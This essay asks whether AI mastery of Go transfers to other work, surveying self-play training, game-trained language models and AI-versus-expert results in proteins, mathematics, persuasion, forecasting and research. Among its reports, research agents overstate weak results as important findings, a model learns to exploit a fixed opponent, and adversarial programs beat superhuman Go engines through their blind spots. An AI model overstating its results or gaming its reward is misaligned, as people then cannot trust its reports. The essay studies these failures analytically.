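People who say that success at Go will carry over to other work can mean that a program that has mastered Go can also do something else, that developers might use the same training method to build a program for another job, or that machines will surpass people in other fields as quickly as they did in Go.

AlphaGo Zero could only play Go, but its training method soon worked for chess and shogi too, and developers now train language models in a related way. Whether machines improve as quickly at another job depends on how much that job has in common with Go.

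### What Go supplies

A program learning Go, such as AlphaGo Zero, has exact rules, a perfect simulator, a clear result and unlimited practice. It also has a fixed set of moves, at most one for each of the board's 361 points plus a pass. Proving a theorem and running a negotiation both take expert judgement, but they differ greatly in how many of these features they share with Go.

| What Go supplies | Proving a stated theorem in a formal language | Running a negotiation |
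|---|---|---|
| Exact rules | Yes | Partly, because the parties can change what they are negotiating about |
| Perfect simulator | Yes, a proof checker | No, since nobody can calculate how the other side will react |
| Clear result | Yes, the checker accepts the proof or rejects it | Partly, because nobody learns whether a better deal was possible |
| Unlimited practice | Nearly, if somebody supplies enough theorems | No |
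| Fixed set of moves | No, but the checker rejects every illegal step | No |

Even a theorem prover has a harder time getting started than a Go program. Every game of Go has a winner, so two programs that move at random still produce something to learn from. A proof checker rejects a nearly complete proof just as it rejects nonsense, so an untrained prover that never succeeds gets no reward. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) reports that DeepMind's AlphaProof started with about 100,000 human proofs before it generated a hundred million more. The table also covers only theorems that someone has already stated, and no checker can judge which theorems are worth proving.

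These differences affect how fast a program can learn. Suppose it needs a hundred million attempts. If a checker takes one second for each, a thousand checkers working in parallel finish in about 28 hours. If each attempt is a real negotiation that lasts a week, running a thousand at a time would take about 1,900 years. A company could finish much sooner by using language models as the other side, but its program would then learn what works on language models, which may not work on people.

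### From AlphaZero to answers a program can check

AlphaZero learns in the same loop as AlphaGo Zero, which Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, describe as an expert, the tree search, teaching an apprentice, the neural network. The search spends more time on moves that turn out well, so the number of times it tries each move is a better guide than the network's first guess. If N(a) is the number of times it tried move a, the network learns to give that move the probability

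π(a) = N(a)^(1/T) / Σ N(b)^(1/T)

where the sum runs over all legal moves b, and T controls how much the most explored move stands out. Suppose the search tries move A 30 times, B 15 times and C 5 times. With T = 1, the network learns to give them 60%, 30% and 10%. With T = 0.5, the formula squares the counts, and the probabilities become 78%, 20% and 2%. The next search starts from these better guesses and improves on them again.

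DeepMind's MuZero keeps the loop, but it learns its own model of what its moves lead to and searches within that instead of using the real rules. Developers therefore no longer have to give the program exact rules or a simulator for looking ahead. But MuZero still needs a real game to practise in and a score to learn from, so it relaxes only some of the requirements.

Developers changed much more when they applied reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, to language models. They have a model attempt a mathematics problem several times, and a program checks each final answer. For a programming task, the program runs the code. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely. The result of such a check is called a verifiable reward.

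In a simple version, the adjustment after each attempt is proportional to R − b, where R is the reward and b is the model's expected reward. Suppose a model plays a game in which the first player wins 60% of the time and loses 40%. If a win counts 1 and a loss −1, the expected reward is 0.2 for the first player and −0.2 for the second. A win then counts 0.8 in training for the first player and 1.2 for the second. Subtracting b keeps the model from getting credit for moving first.

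A language model trained on problems with automatically checked answers learns by trial and error, as AlphaZero did. But it starts with an enormous amount of human writing instead of random play. It usually considers alternatives by writing them out, without a separate tree search. It also has no opponent that improves along with it, so people have to supply problems of the right difficulty.

This kind of training can also improve performance on tasks it didn't cover. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compares more than 20 models that were good at mathematics. Those trained by reinforcement learning tended to be better at other tasks too, while those trained to imitate written solutions often were not. The researchers found the same difference when they trained models on mathematics problems alone. How far such gains extend is still disputed, as *How RL Reshapes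 LLM Reasoning* (2026) acknowledges.

### Silver and Sutton's case for experience

David Silver, who helped build AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, accept much of the objection that games are closed systems. They write that game-playing agents "did not leap the gap" to open-ended problems with many rewards, none of which seems well defined. Language models can do a far wider range of tasks because they imitate people. But Silver and Sutton think imitation alone is unlikely to take machines beyond people in many important fields, and that good human data is running out. They want to combine the breadth of language models with AlphaZero's ability to discover things for itself.

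Silver and Sutton want rewards to come from the results of acting on a model's answer. At present, an expert often rates the answer before anyone has acted on it. If the expert reads a cake recipe and gives it a high mark, the model learns to write recipes that experts like, and it can't discover a better one that experts underrate. If someone bakes the cake and reports how it tasted, the model learns from the result. They call such rewards grounded and list many possible sources, including costs, exam results and heart rates. They also want agents to keep learning for years and to plan with a learned model of the world, as MuZero plans with a learned model of a game.

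Grounded rewards would help in tasks that lack a clear result like Go's, but they don't provide the unlimited practice that Go allows. One of Silver and Sutton's examples is an agent that tries to reduce global warming and is rewarded based on measurements of carbon dioxide. It would have only one atmosphere to practise on and would wait years to see the effects of its actions. It could practise faster in a learned model of the climate and the economy, but somebody would still have to check that model against real events, which unfold slowly.

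A measurement can also miss what people want. A tutoring program rewarded for exam results may mostly teach exam technique. Silver and Sutton suggest letting users' feedback adjust the reward during learning. This brings back some of the human judgement they hoped to escape, though people would judge results instead of proposals.

The blogger Gerard Sans is much more hostile. In *Entry #3*, he accuses Silver and Sutton of dismissing profound challenges and risking a dangerously misleading account of AI progress.

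*Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) reports that language models trained by reinforcement learning on chess levelled off well below human experts, even when a separate chess network scored the moves, which gives a model more to learn from than the result of a game. Training them first on examples of reasoning from OpenAI's o3 didn't help either. The researchers suspect that the models had read too little about chess, and that this kind of training can't make up for missing knowledge. They think reinforcement learning worked in mathematics because the models had already read so much of it.

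If that is right, then in fields that people have hardly written about, experience will add less than Silver and Sutton hope. But AlphaZero learned chess without any human games, so this can't be a limit of reinforcement learning in general. The limit more likely comes from how researchers currently apply reinforcement learning to language models.

### Training language models on games

A language model can play games and also do other work, so researchers can test directly whether what it learns from games carries over. In the best-known attempt, *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) had language models play three small games against themselves: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a very simple form of poker), and a negotiation game. The models received a reward only for the result. *SPIRAL* then tested them on eight benchmarks that had not been part of this training, six in mathematics and two in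 general knowledge and reasoning.

The average reasoning score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, rose from 34.0% to 44.5% after it trained by playing games against itself. Liu and colleagues also trained a copy to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model, but it reached only 39.7%. Training against a fixed opponent also worked less well than self-play. A model trained against one of Google's Gemini models went from winning no games to winning 62.5%, but its reasoning scores stopped improving, apparently because it had learned to exploit that opponent.

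Liu and colleagues think that the models learned ways of reasoning that also help in mathematics. They had another model label the reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 solutions to mathematics problems. Late in training, the models reasoned case by case in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. They calculated expected values in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions. These figures show similar reasoning in games and mathematics, but not that the games caused it.

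Part of the gain may come from the model learning to reason for longer and finish properly, which training on any task with a checked answer may teach a "base" model. Such a model has learned to predict text but has had little training in answering questions. Before the game training, Qwen3-4B-Base won 17.5% of its tic-tac-toe games against a Gemini model, while a player that chose moves at random won 24.5%. Qwen3-4B-Base was probably failing to give legal moves in the right format.

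The other results fit this explanation. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised the average to 43.4%, nearly as much as training on all three games, and such a tiny game is unlikely to contain most of what a model needs for competition mathematics. Models that already had more training gained much less. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved by 2.0 points, and a DeepSeek model that had already learned to reason by 1.4.

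A low starting score can also exaggerate a gain. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models and found that most had seriously underreported the models' performance before training. In some cases, the trained model did worse than the original when both were properly tested. A forum version of their analysis, *Incorrect baseline evaluations*, adds that better prompts and settings could produce the same improvement without training.

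Starting scores for the same model also differ between the game experiments. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Liu and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B-Base scored 73.4% before training. Molfetta and colleagues report 56.4%, rising to 74.0% after game training, so their trained model did about as well as the untrained one in the other study. The two groups may have used different settings, which can apparently change the score as much as the training did.

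Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Stratagem*, ran SPIRAL's official code on the same base model and did not reproduce the reported gain on the AMC-23 mathematics test. Their SPIRAL model scored 45%, while the untrained model had scored 50%. Liu and colleagues had reported a rise from 42.4% to 61.6%. But Feng and colleagues were presenting a rival method, and the test has only 40 problems, so a difference of five points may be just two problems.

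Later experiments compared games with other training material, which is a better test of whether games are special. *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write 26 new games. A second model programmed each game independently from the same description, and the researchers rejected any game whose two versions disagreed. A larger model then played the games against itself, and Qwen3-4B-Base learned from the records. Its average on 13 benchmarks rose from 45.5% to 62.5%. With the same teacher and the same amount of training, it averaged 60.6% when trained on SPIRAL's three games and 60.8% when trained on reasoning problems unrelated to games. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from imitating a better model, and the new games added only about two points more than ordinary problems did. Self-play afterwards raised the score to 64.9%.

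In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small model on 100 game tasks, 100 mathematics problems or 100 programming problems. The game-trained copy did best on a separate collection of reasoning puzzles, beating the mathematics-trained copy by 1.2 percentage points (uncertainty range 0.4 to 2.0). The comparison favoured games somewhat, because the puzzles included some games and because a game task can produce endless new positions while a mathematics problem stays the same. Results on competition mathematics and real software problems were inconclusive.

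Molfetta and colleagues tested whether a very strong teacher matters. They turned the tree searches of expert game programs into written explanations for language models to learn from. As a control, they used moves by a simple rule-based player.

The table gives average scores from these experiments. Each study used its own set of tests, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Study and model | Before | After game training | Comparison |
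|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 44.5 | 39.7 after imitating games |
| Liu and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.9 | 25.0 after imitating games |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 62.5 | 60.8 with non-game problems |
| Creus Castanyer and colleagues, Qwen3.5-4B | 56.0 | 63.5 | 62.3 with mathematics |
| Molfetta and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Base | 24.1 | 36.6 | 33.9 with the simple player |
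| Molfetta and colleagues, Qwen3-8B, reasoning at length | 74.9 | 75.0 | 74.9 with the simple player |
| Molfetta and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5 | 19.2 | 19.3 with the simple player |

Skill at games seems to carry over a little. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) also found that training on puzzles alone could help a model with hard mathematics, though it tested only one model. But the large gains appear in small models with little earlier training, and training on other material produces most of the same benefit. All of these tests also have answers that a program can check, so a model that gets better at mathematics after playing poker has moved from one closed problem to another. That improvement is little evidence of whether it could run a company.

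SPIRAL simplifies negotiation into a game where one player's gain is always the other's loss, which removes any reward for finding a deal that benefits both. Suppose a real buyer and seller can choose between a deal worth 5 to the buyer and 6 to the seller, and one worth 2 to the buyer and 1 to the seller. A buyer trained to get more than the seller should prefer the second deal, although both would be better off with the first.

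### General-purpose models as game players

Researchers have also tested transfer in the other direction, by having general-purpose models play games. In August 2025, Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions, launched Game Arena with a chess tournament for eight language models. Take Take Take's *Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Tournament* describes a knockout with up to four games per match. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* announced plans to add Go and poker. Game Arena added poker in February 2026, along with Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify a hidden enemy by talking. Kelly (2026) reported in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that Google's own Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash were leading in chess and Werewolf.

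These rankings compare language models only with each other, so they don't show how Gemini 3 Pro would do against a club player or against Stockfish, a leading chess program that examines millions of positions per second. Kelly says that language models instead rely on pattern recognition and "intuition" to narrow down the moves, as people do. Simon described grandmasters in much the same way, but playing in a similar style doesn't make a model equally strong. *ChessArena* (2025) found limits in language models' strategic reasoning at chess and tried to reduce them with extra training.

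Hassabis recalls that AlphaZero needed only hours of training to beat the best specialised chess programs of its time. The language models trained on chess in 2025 stopped improving before they reached the level of human experts. So far, broad ability has not made language models as good at chess as specialised programs.

As on ARC-AGI-3, scores depend heavily on how researchers present the game. Creus Castanyer and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol on Craftax, a game in which players explore nine floors, gather resources and try to survive. The model earned 0.3% of the maximum reward when it read the game's original text descriptions, 3.7% when it saw images and 11.4% when it read a map made of symbols. It reached 15.8% at its highest reasoning effort. GPT-6 Astra earned 51.4% with the same map and memory aids, though in only one attempt.

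A general-purpose model may not need to play chess well itself. Hassabis expects future systems to call on specialised programs, and a model that can run the chess program Stockfish can play as well as Stockfish. But this only helps where someone has already built such a program, which is easiest for tasks that resemble Go.

### How superhuman Go programs lose

Go programs turned out to be less reliable than their results suggested. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs solely to beat KataGo, the leading open-source Go program. These attackers won more than 97% of their games against KataGo running at superhuman strength. They won without playing Go well, using unusual strategies that wouldn't fool an amateur but led KataGo into serious blunders.

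The same attack, without further training, also worked against other superhuman Go programs, and human experts learned to use it without help from a computer.

By the Elo formula, a score of 97% means a lead of about 600 points, so the attackers would rank far above a superhuman program even though they play badly. Elo ratings rely on the assumption that someone who beats a strong player will also beat weaker ones, which is false here.

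Self-play probably explains part of the weakness. A program that practises against itself mostly sees the positions that good play leads to. It gets little practice with strange positions that its usual opponent would never choose, even if people find them easy to understand.

Extra training has not solved the problem. Wang and colleagues found that the main weakness remained in versions of KataGo trained against their attack. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes three further defences, including one that replaced KataGo's type of neural network in case that design caused the weakness. Attackers could still beat every defended version with the same general kind of play.

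These failures are discouraging because such a weakness should be relatively easy to fix in Go. The programs already play far better than people on average, and the researchers note that making them harder to trick need not make them weaker in ordinary games. In many other fields, developers have to give up some average performance to gain reliability.

How much this matters outside games depends on who chooses the situations a program faces. Suppose it makes a mistake in one of every 1,000 ordinary cases. If it sorts 10,000 holiday photographs, it gets about ten wrong, which does little harm. If it approves payments, a criminal who discovers a case it gets wrong can submit that case repeatedly, so the average error rate is a poor guide to how often it will fail.

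Changing conditions can cause similar trouble even without an opponent. A new law or product may make a rare case common, and a program that did well on last year's work may suddenly do badly. People make mistakes in unfamiliar situations too, but someone who loses twice to the same trick will usually try to work out why. KataGo doesn't learn from a defeat until somebody retrains it. Silver and Sutton's agents would keep learning as they worked, which should help, though the failed defences show that more training doesn't guarantee a fix.

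A machine's wins against people facing it for the first time are weak evidence that it has surpassed humans in fields such as negotiation or computer security. A better test would give skilled people weeks to study the machine and pay them for each way they found to beat it.

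## What has happened in fields outside games

Outside games, machines have recently matched or passed experts at predicting the shapes of proteins, solving olympiad problems, changing strangers' minds in writing, and forecasting events a few months ahead. They have made much less progress at judging what makes research worth publishing. The quality of the evidence varies a lot between fields. Biologists have tested protein predictions every two years since 1994, whereas the largest comparison of chatbots with expert persuaders began only in October 2025.

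### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. In a contest called CASP, research groups try to predict the shapes of proteins from their amino acid sequences. Experimenters have already worked out these shapes but not yet published them.

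People seemed to have a useful intuition for how proteins fold. In 2011, players of Foldit, an online puzzle game about protein folding, produced a model of an enzyme from a monkey virus. The model let researchers work out the enzyme's structure after more than a decade of failed attempts.

CASP's main score, GDT, runs from 0 to 100. Assessors lay the predicted shape over the real one and find the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-millionths of a millimetre) of the right place. The score is the average of the four percentages. Assessors informally treat a score of about 90 as comparable to an experimental result.

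The hardest proteins to predict are those with no known relative whose structure a program could copy. For most of the decade before 2018, the best group's median score on them was around 40 or lower, with no clear upward trend. DeepMind's AlphaFold scored 58.9 in 2018, but the next two groups scored 52.5 and 52.4 with related methods, so the whole field shared much of the improvement. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist working on the same problem, judged that AlphaFold had brought about two contests' worth of progress in one. In 2020 a redesigned AlphaFold scored 87.0 on the hardest proteins and 92.4 across all of them, far ahead of every other group.

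As with Go, the size of the jump depends on the assumed rate of earlier progress. Scores rose from about 40 in 2016 to about 87 with AlphaFold in 2020, a gain of 47 points in four years. At five points a year, a generous estimate of the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 9.4 years, so AlphaFold was about five years ahead of the trend. At two points a year, it was almost twenty years ahead. The earlier record was nearly flat, so the larger figure is easier to defend, and AlphaFold is a better candidate for a discontinuity than AlphaGo.

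Progress in CASP, the protein structure prediction contest, isn't an example of machines quickly passing through the range of human ability, because CASP compares programs' predictions with experimental results, and nobody can work out a protein's shape just by reading its sequence.

A gradualist can point out that AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 structures that experimenters had published over several decades. Academics had also developed the idea of comparing related sequences to work out which parts of a protein touch each other. Yudkowsky could reply that the other groups had the same data and two years' warning after 2018, and still fell far behind.

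Biologists still need experiments to learn much of what they want to know, such as how a protein changes shape as it works and, often, what a single mutation does to it.

### Mathematics

At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), school students get six problems worth seven points each, over two sessions of four and a half hours each. They must write proofs, and the harder problems usually need an idea beyond the standard methods.

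*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records two forecasts of whether an AI built before the International Mathematical Olympiad could win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. Christiano thought a bronze or silver was more likely, at perhaps 20%. Traders on Manifold, a prediction market, thought gold was more likely than either man did. One trader described betting the market's probability of a gold down from 58% to 40%.

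The first medal-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad came in July 2024, when DeepMind announced that two of its programs had solved four of the six problems. AlphaProof searches for proofs in a formal language, much as AlphaZero searches for moves, and AlphaGeometry 2 solves geometry problems. Their 28 points would have earned a silver medal, one point short of gold. But people had translated the problems into formal language for the programs, which needed up to three days for some of them, so the result isn't strictly comparable with a student's.

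In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each claimed 35 points at the International Math Olympiad, exactly enough for gold. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (2025), an experimental language model wrote proofs in ordinary language under the students' time limits, without tools or the internet. OpenAI's result remains a company claim because it asked former medallists to grade the proofs, while the olympiad's own graders marked Google's.

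The score rose by only seven points between 2024 and 2025, the value of one problem. That was not a discontinuity in the score, but the gold came earlier than both men had thought likely. The method changed far more than the score, from specialised programs that needed translators and extra days to general language models that worked within the time limit.

Christiano and Yudkowsky had borrowed their bet's conditions from the IMO Grand Challenge, which required computer-checkable proofs from a program that its developers had made public before the contest. OpenAI's model met neither condition. But Christiano wrote on the page for the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he hoped the bet would depend on whether an AI built before the olympiad could get a gold. Google's result seems to satisfy that, so Yudkowsky won in substance.

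Yudkowsky had given the gold twice the probability that Christiano had, so the result doubles his weight as a forecaster relative to Christiano's. A miss would have raised Christiano's relative weight by only about 10%. One reader thought doubling was far too much for a question neither man had studied closely, and Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable to change one's mind very little.

Christiano did better with a second forecast. He gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of the four years, and he set a rule in advance for choosing that problem. According to *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, the rule picked problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. Otherwise it picked problem 6. In 2024 the second exception applied, so the rule picked problem 3. AlphaProof failed on that problem,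 although it solved problem 6, which only five students managed. In 2025 the rule picked problem 6, a combinatorics problem that neither company's model solved.

In 2022, a commenter who had served on the jury of a similar competition warned that these two events were much less alike than Christiano's probabilities implied. Using the 2015 problems as an example, the commenter said a program might score 35 points without coming close to solving the hard combinatorics problem. Both companies reported that score in 2025, though using general models rather than the specialised solvers the commenter had in mind.

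Research problems are a harder test, and claims about them need more checking. The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom lists on a website. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of the open ones. Bloom replied that "open" on his site only meant he didn't know of a solution, and that the model had found proofs other people had already published. Three months later, the mathematician Terence Tao reported that AI tools had solved another of the problems more or less by themselves, apparently without an earlier proof to copy. A count of solved Erdős problems is hard to interpret because some have defeated leading mathematicians while others have attracted hardly any attention.

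By late 2026, models had solved nearly all the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, and CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that AI has recently solved century-old problems. In December, three American agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, quote the agencies as saying that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reports that experts see no evidence that AI has cracked modern encryption.

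It is getting hard to name a kind of well-defined mathematical problem that people reliably solve better than machines. The clearest remaining human contribution is deciding which questions and theories are worth pursuing, which no benchmark measures well.

### Persuasion

Persuasion seems to be a highly intuitive skill. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) that early AI systems were on average no more persuasive than people, and that a debating program described in 2021 could not match professional debaters. Later studies suggested that chatbots equalled or beat ordinary online workers, but nobody knew how they compared with experts who had a strong reason to win.

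Hackenburg and colleagues had members of the British public rate their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discuss it in writing with a person or an AI, and then rate their agreement again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to prepare for about eight hours, and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000.

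The table shows how far each group moved opinion, compared with a chat about something unrelated to politics.

| Persuader | Average shift in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers from a tournament of 1,154 online workers | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI, first two studies combined | 13.9 |

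The human range is narrow enough that a steadily improving machine could cross it quickly. Only 3.6 points separate the random workers from the elite debaters, and the AI was another 4.6 points ahead of the debaters in the direct comparison. None of the 275 people in the first two studies had an estimated effect above the AI's, and the highest estimate for any of them was 9.9.

Coaching helped less than it seems to have helped Go players. The debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI, see which of their conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable factual claims per conversation, but the gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

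The AI's advantage came largely from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

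The machine won by saying more, and at human speed it was about as good as a champion debater. It had not found subtle cues that experts had missed, whereas AlphaGo apparently had. The rules of the test also helped it a little, because people couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, and a real campaign worker could do both.

In another experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. The AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The claim that AI was more than three times as effective comes from these figures. That ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, but the AI's lead of 14.7 pence is well established.

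By September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

Nobody can say whether AI suddenly became better at persuasion, because there is no series of comparable earlier tests. The studies that suggest it went from no better than average to well ahead of champions within a few years used different tasks. The experiments covered only written conversations between strangers, so people may still be better face to face or with friends who trust them.

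### Forecasting

Forecasters estimate the probability of events such as an election result or a change in the oil price. The best, known as superforecasters, are consistently more accurate than other people. One experienced forecaster wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says that this was probably true then but no longer is. He has been working with Preseen, a company that sells AI forecasts, so he has an interest in the subject.

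The forecasting platform Metaculus runs two kinds of contest that include machines. One is a seasonal cup that anyone can enter. The other is a series in which a team of the ten best AI forecasters, or bots, competes with ten professionals on the same questions. In that series, a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Best AI in the cup | Bot team against professionals |
|---|---|---|
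| Third quarter of 2024 | | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 25th | −20.0 |
| Summer 2025 | 8th | |
| Autumn 2025 | 4th | |
| Spring 2026 | 3rd | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 1st | −0.26 |

Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes the forecasting cup that ended on 5 September 2026, the first that an AI won. Other AIs came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars developing the winner, and beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

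The win made news, but it followed a fairly steady climb up the rankings. A high place in the cup is also weaker evidence of forecasting skill than it seems. Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *Computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025) points out that most entrants are amateurs, some of whom answer only a few questions, and that the scoring rewards answering more of them. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in summer 2025 one of Metaculus's own bots came 37th of 551 entrants, but also 37th of the 51 who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions.

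The contests with professionals are a better test, and their results are closer to a jump. Metaculus acknowledges that the first four showed no clear improvement. The gap then shrank from 20.0 points to 1.25 in less than a year, a change about four times its standard error. This change can't be converted into years of progress, because there was no clear earlier rate of progress to compare it with.

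The gap may have shrunk partly because the questions changed. The difference between the two teams varied much less from question to question in spring 2026 than in the second quarter of 2025, with a standard deviation of about 18 points instead of 42. This could be because the bots had started to forecast more like professionals or because the new questions were more predictable. If the questions were more predictable, both teams would have given similar answers, and the gap would have shrunk even if the bots had not improved.

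The latest results, published on 1 December in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), show the professionals still ahead by 0.26 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot, down from nine in spring. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that AI forecasters now equal or beat top human performance on traditional questions, though "equal" fits these results better than "beat".

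Forecasters who extrapolated from trends were not very surprised, and were less surprised than people who thought forecasting depended on judgement. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) published projections that AI would pass its user community by April and the professionals by mid-2027. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* says that people who extend trend lines had long expected AI to overtake the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027.

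Telling the Future explains why judgement mattered less in forecasting than its author had believed. Human forecasters often rely on a feel for how things usually go because a full analysis would take too long. An AI can do a week's research in half an hour, including reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic, so it needs fewer shortcuts. As in persuasion, the machine partly replaced intuition by doing more work than any person could.

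Professionals probably still forecast the distant future better than AI does, though AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to check. About a year before Astral Codex Ten's November article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. The experts consulted for the article expected AI to improve gradually on such questions.

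### Research judgement and software

Researchers have to decide what evidence would answer a question and when to abandon an approach, and no program can check those decisions. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how well an AI agent makes them in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, computers for experiments and internet access. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

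The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions much like the authors' own, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as important findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. When AI reviewers criticised the work, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing the design. Both finished with more than half of the money unspent.

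These failures look like poor judgement about when work is good enough, since the AI reviewers had raised many of the same problems as the human reviewers, but the agents did not respond to the criticism well. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software failed in nearly all the same ways.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The study also had no human comparison. The original authors had worked on their questions for months, and a good researcher given six days might also have produced a poor paper. Stronger models have come out since, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with some of them.

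Other AI-written papers have passed blind review, including one of three sent to a 2025 workshop. But developers can submit many papers and report only the successes, and reviewers disagree a lot. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if they were reviewed again.

AI agents have already beaten experts at research tasks with a fixed score, such as speeding up the training of a small language model. Within a single profession, then, machines have surpassed people at the parts a program can score but remain well behind at some others.

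In September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, without a matching rise in downloads. The weak links that Jones describes in the economy, in this case the work other than coding, could explain the difference. Suppose a release takes 100 hours of work, 36 of them coding. If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast, those 36 hours shrink to about 13, the whole job takes 77 hours, and releases rise by 30%. The real figures may have another cause, since some of the extra code may have been unnecessary.

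### Verifiable rewards and earlier investment

Machines may improve suddenly in fields where a program can check the result or, as Christiano argues, in fields where few people had been trying. The table compares both explanations with what has happened in each field. Its entries on earlier effort are rough judgements, because nobody has published comparable spending figures.

| Field | Can a program check results? | Earlier effort on that task | What happened |
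|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structure | Yes, against known structures | Many academic groups, modest budgets | Probable discontinuity by 2020 |
| Olympiad mathematics | Yes, if the proof is formal | Small, then large | Forecasting surprise |
| Persuasion | Only by asking people | Small | Probably a quick crossing, no trend to compare |
| Forecasting | Yes, once the event has happened | Small | Rapid catch-up to rough parity |
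| Research judgement | No | Very large spending on AI research | Machines still behind |

In four of the five fields, results can be checked. Forecasting resembles mathematics in this respect, because developers can give a bot only the information available before a past event, score its forecast against what happened, and repeat the test as often as they like.

Persuasion is a poor fit for the explanation based on checkable results. Hackenburg and colleagues used ordinary commercial models and instructed them to rely on information, so the models apparently didn't need a special reward for changing minds. General training may already enable them to write many relevant claims quickly. Checkable results also don't explain when machines surpass people. Chess always had a clear winner but still took machines 49 years, and programs that check formal proofs have existed since around 1970.

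Christiano's explanation doesn't easily fit protein structure prediction, because about a hundred groups were entering CASP by 2018 and a good method was plainly valuable to drug companies. He could answer that academic groups had far less money and engineering help than DeepMind, which is also how he explains Go. But without spending figures, this answer comes close to using the sudden progress itself as evidence that the field was uncrowded.

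Mathematics offers evidence both for and against his view. Once two rich companies were competing, they reached the same score in the same month, as he expects in a crowded field. But he had put the chance of a result that good at only 8%.

Most of the ability of Liang's forecasting bot came from language models that had cost other companies enormous sums. Counting the people who work on an exact task, as Christiano proposed, misses this investment. Liang's 150 hours of work, taken alone, would suggest an almost empty field in which one clever person could overtake everybody.

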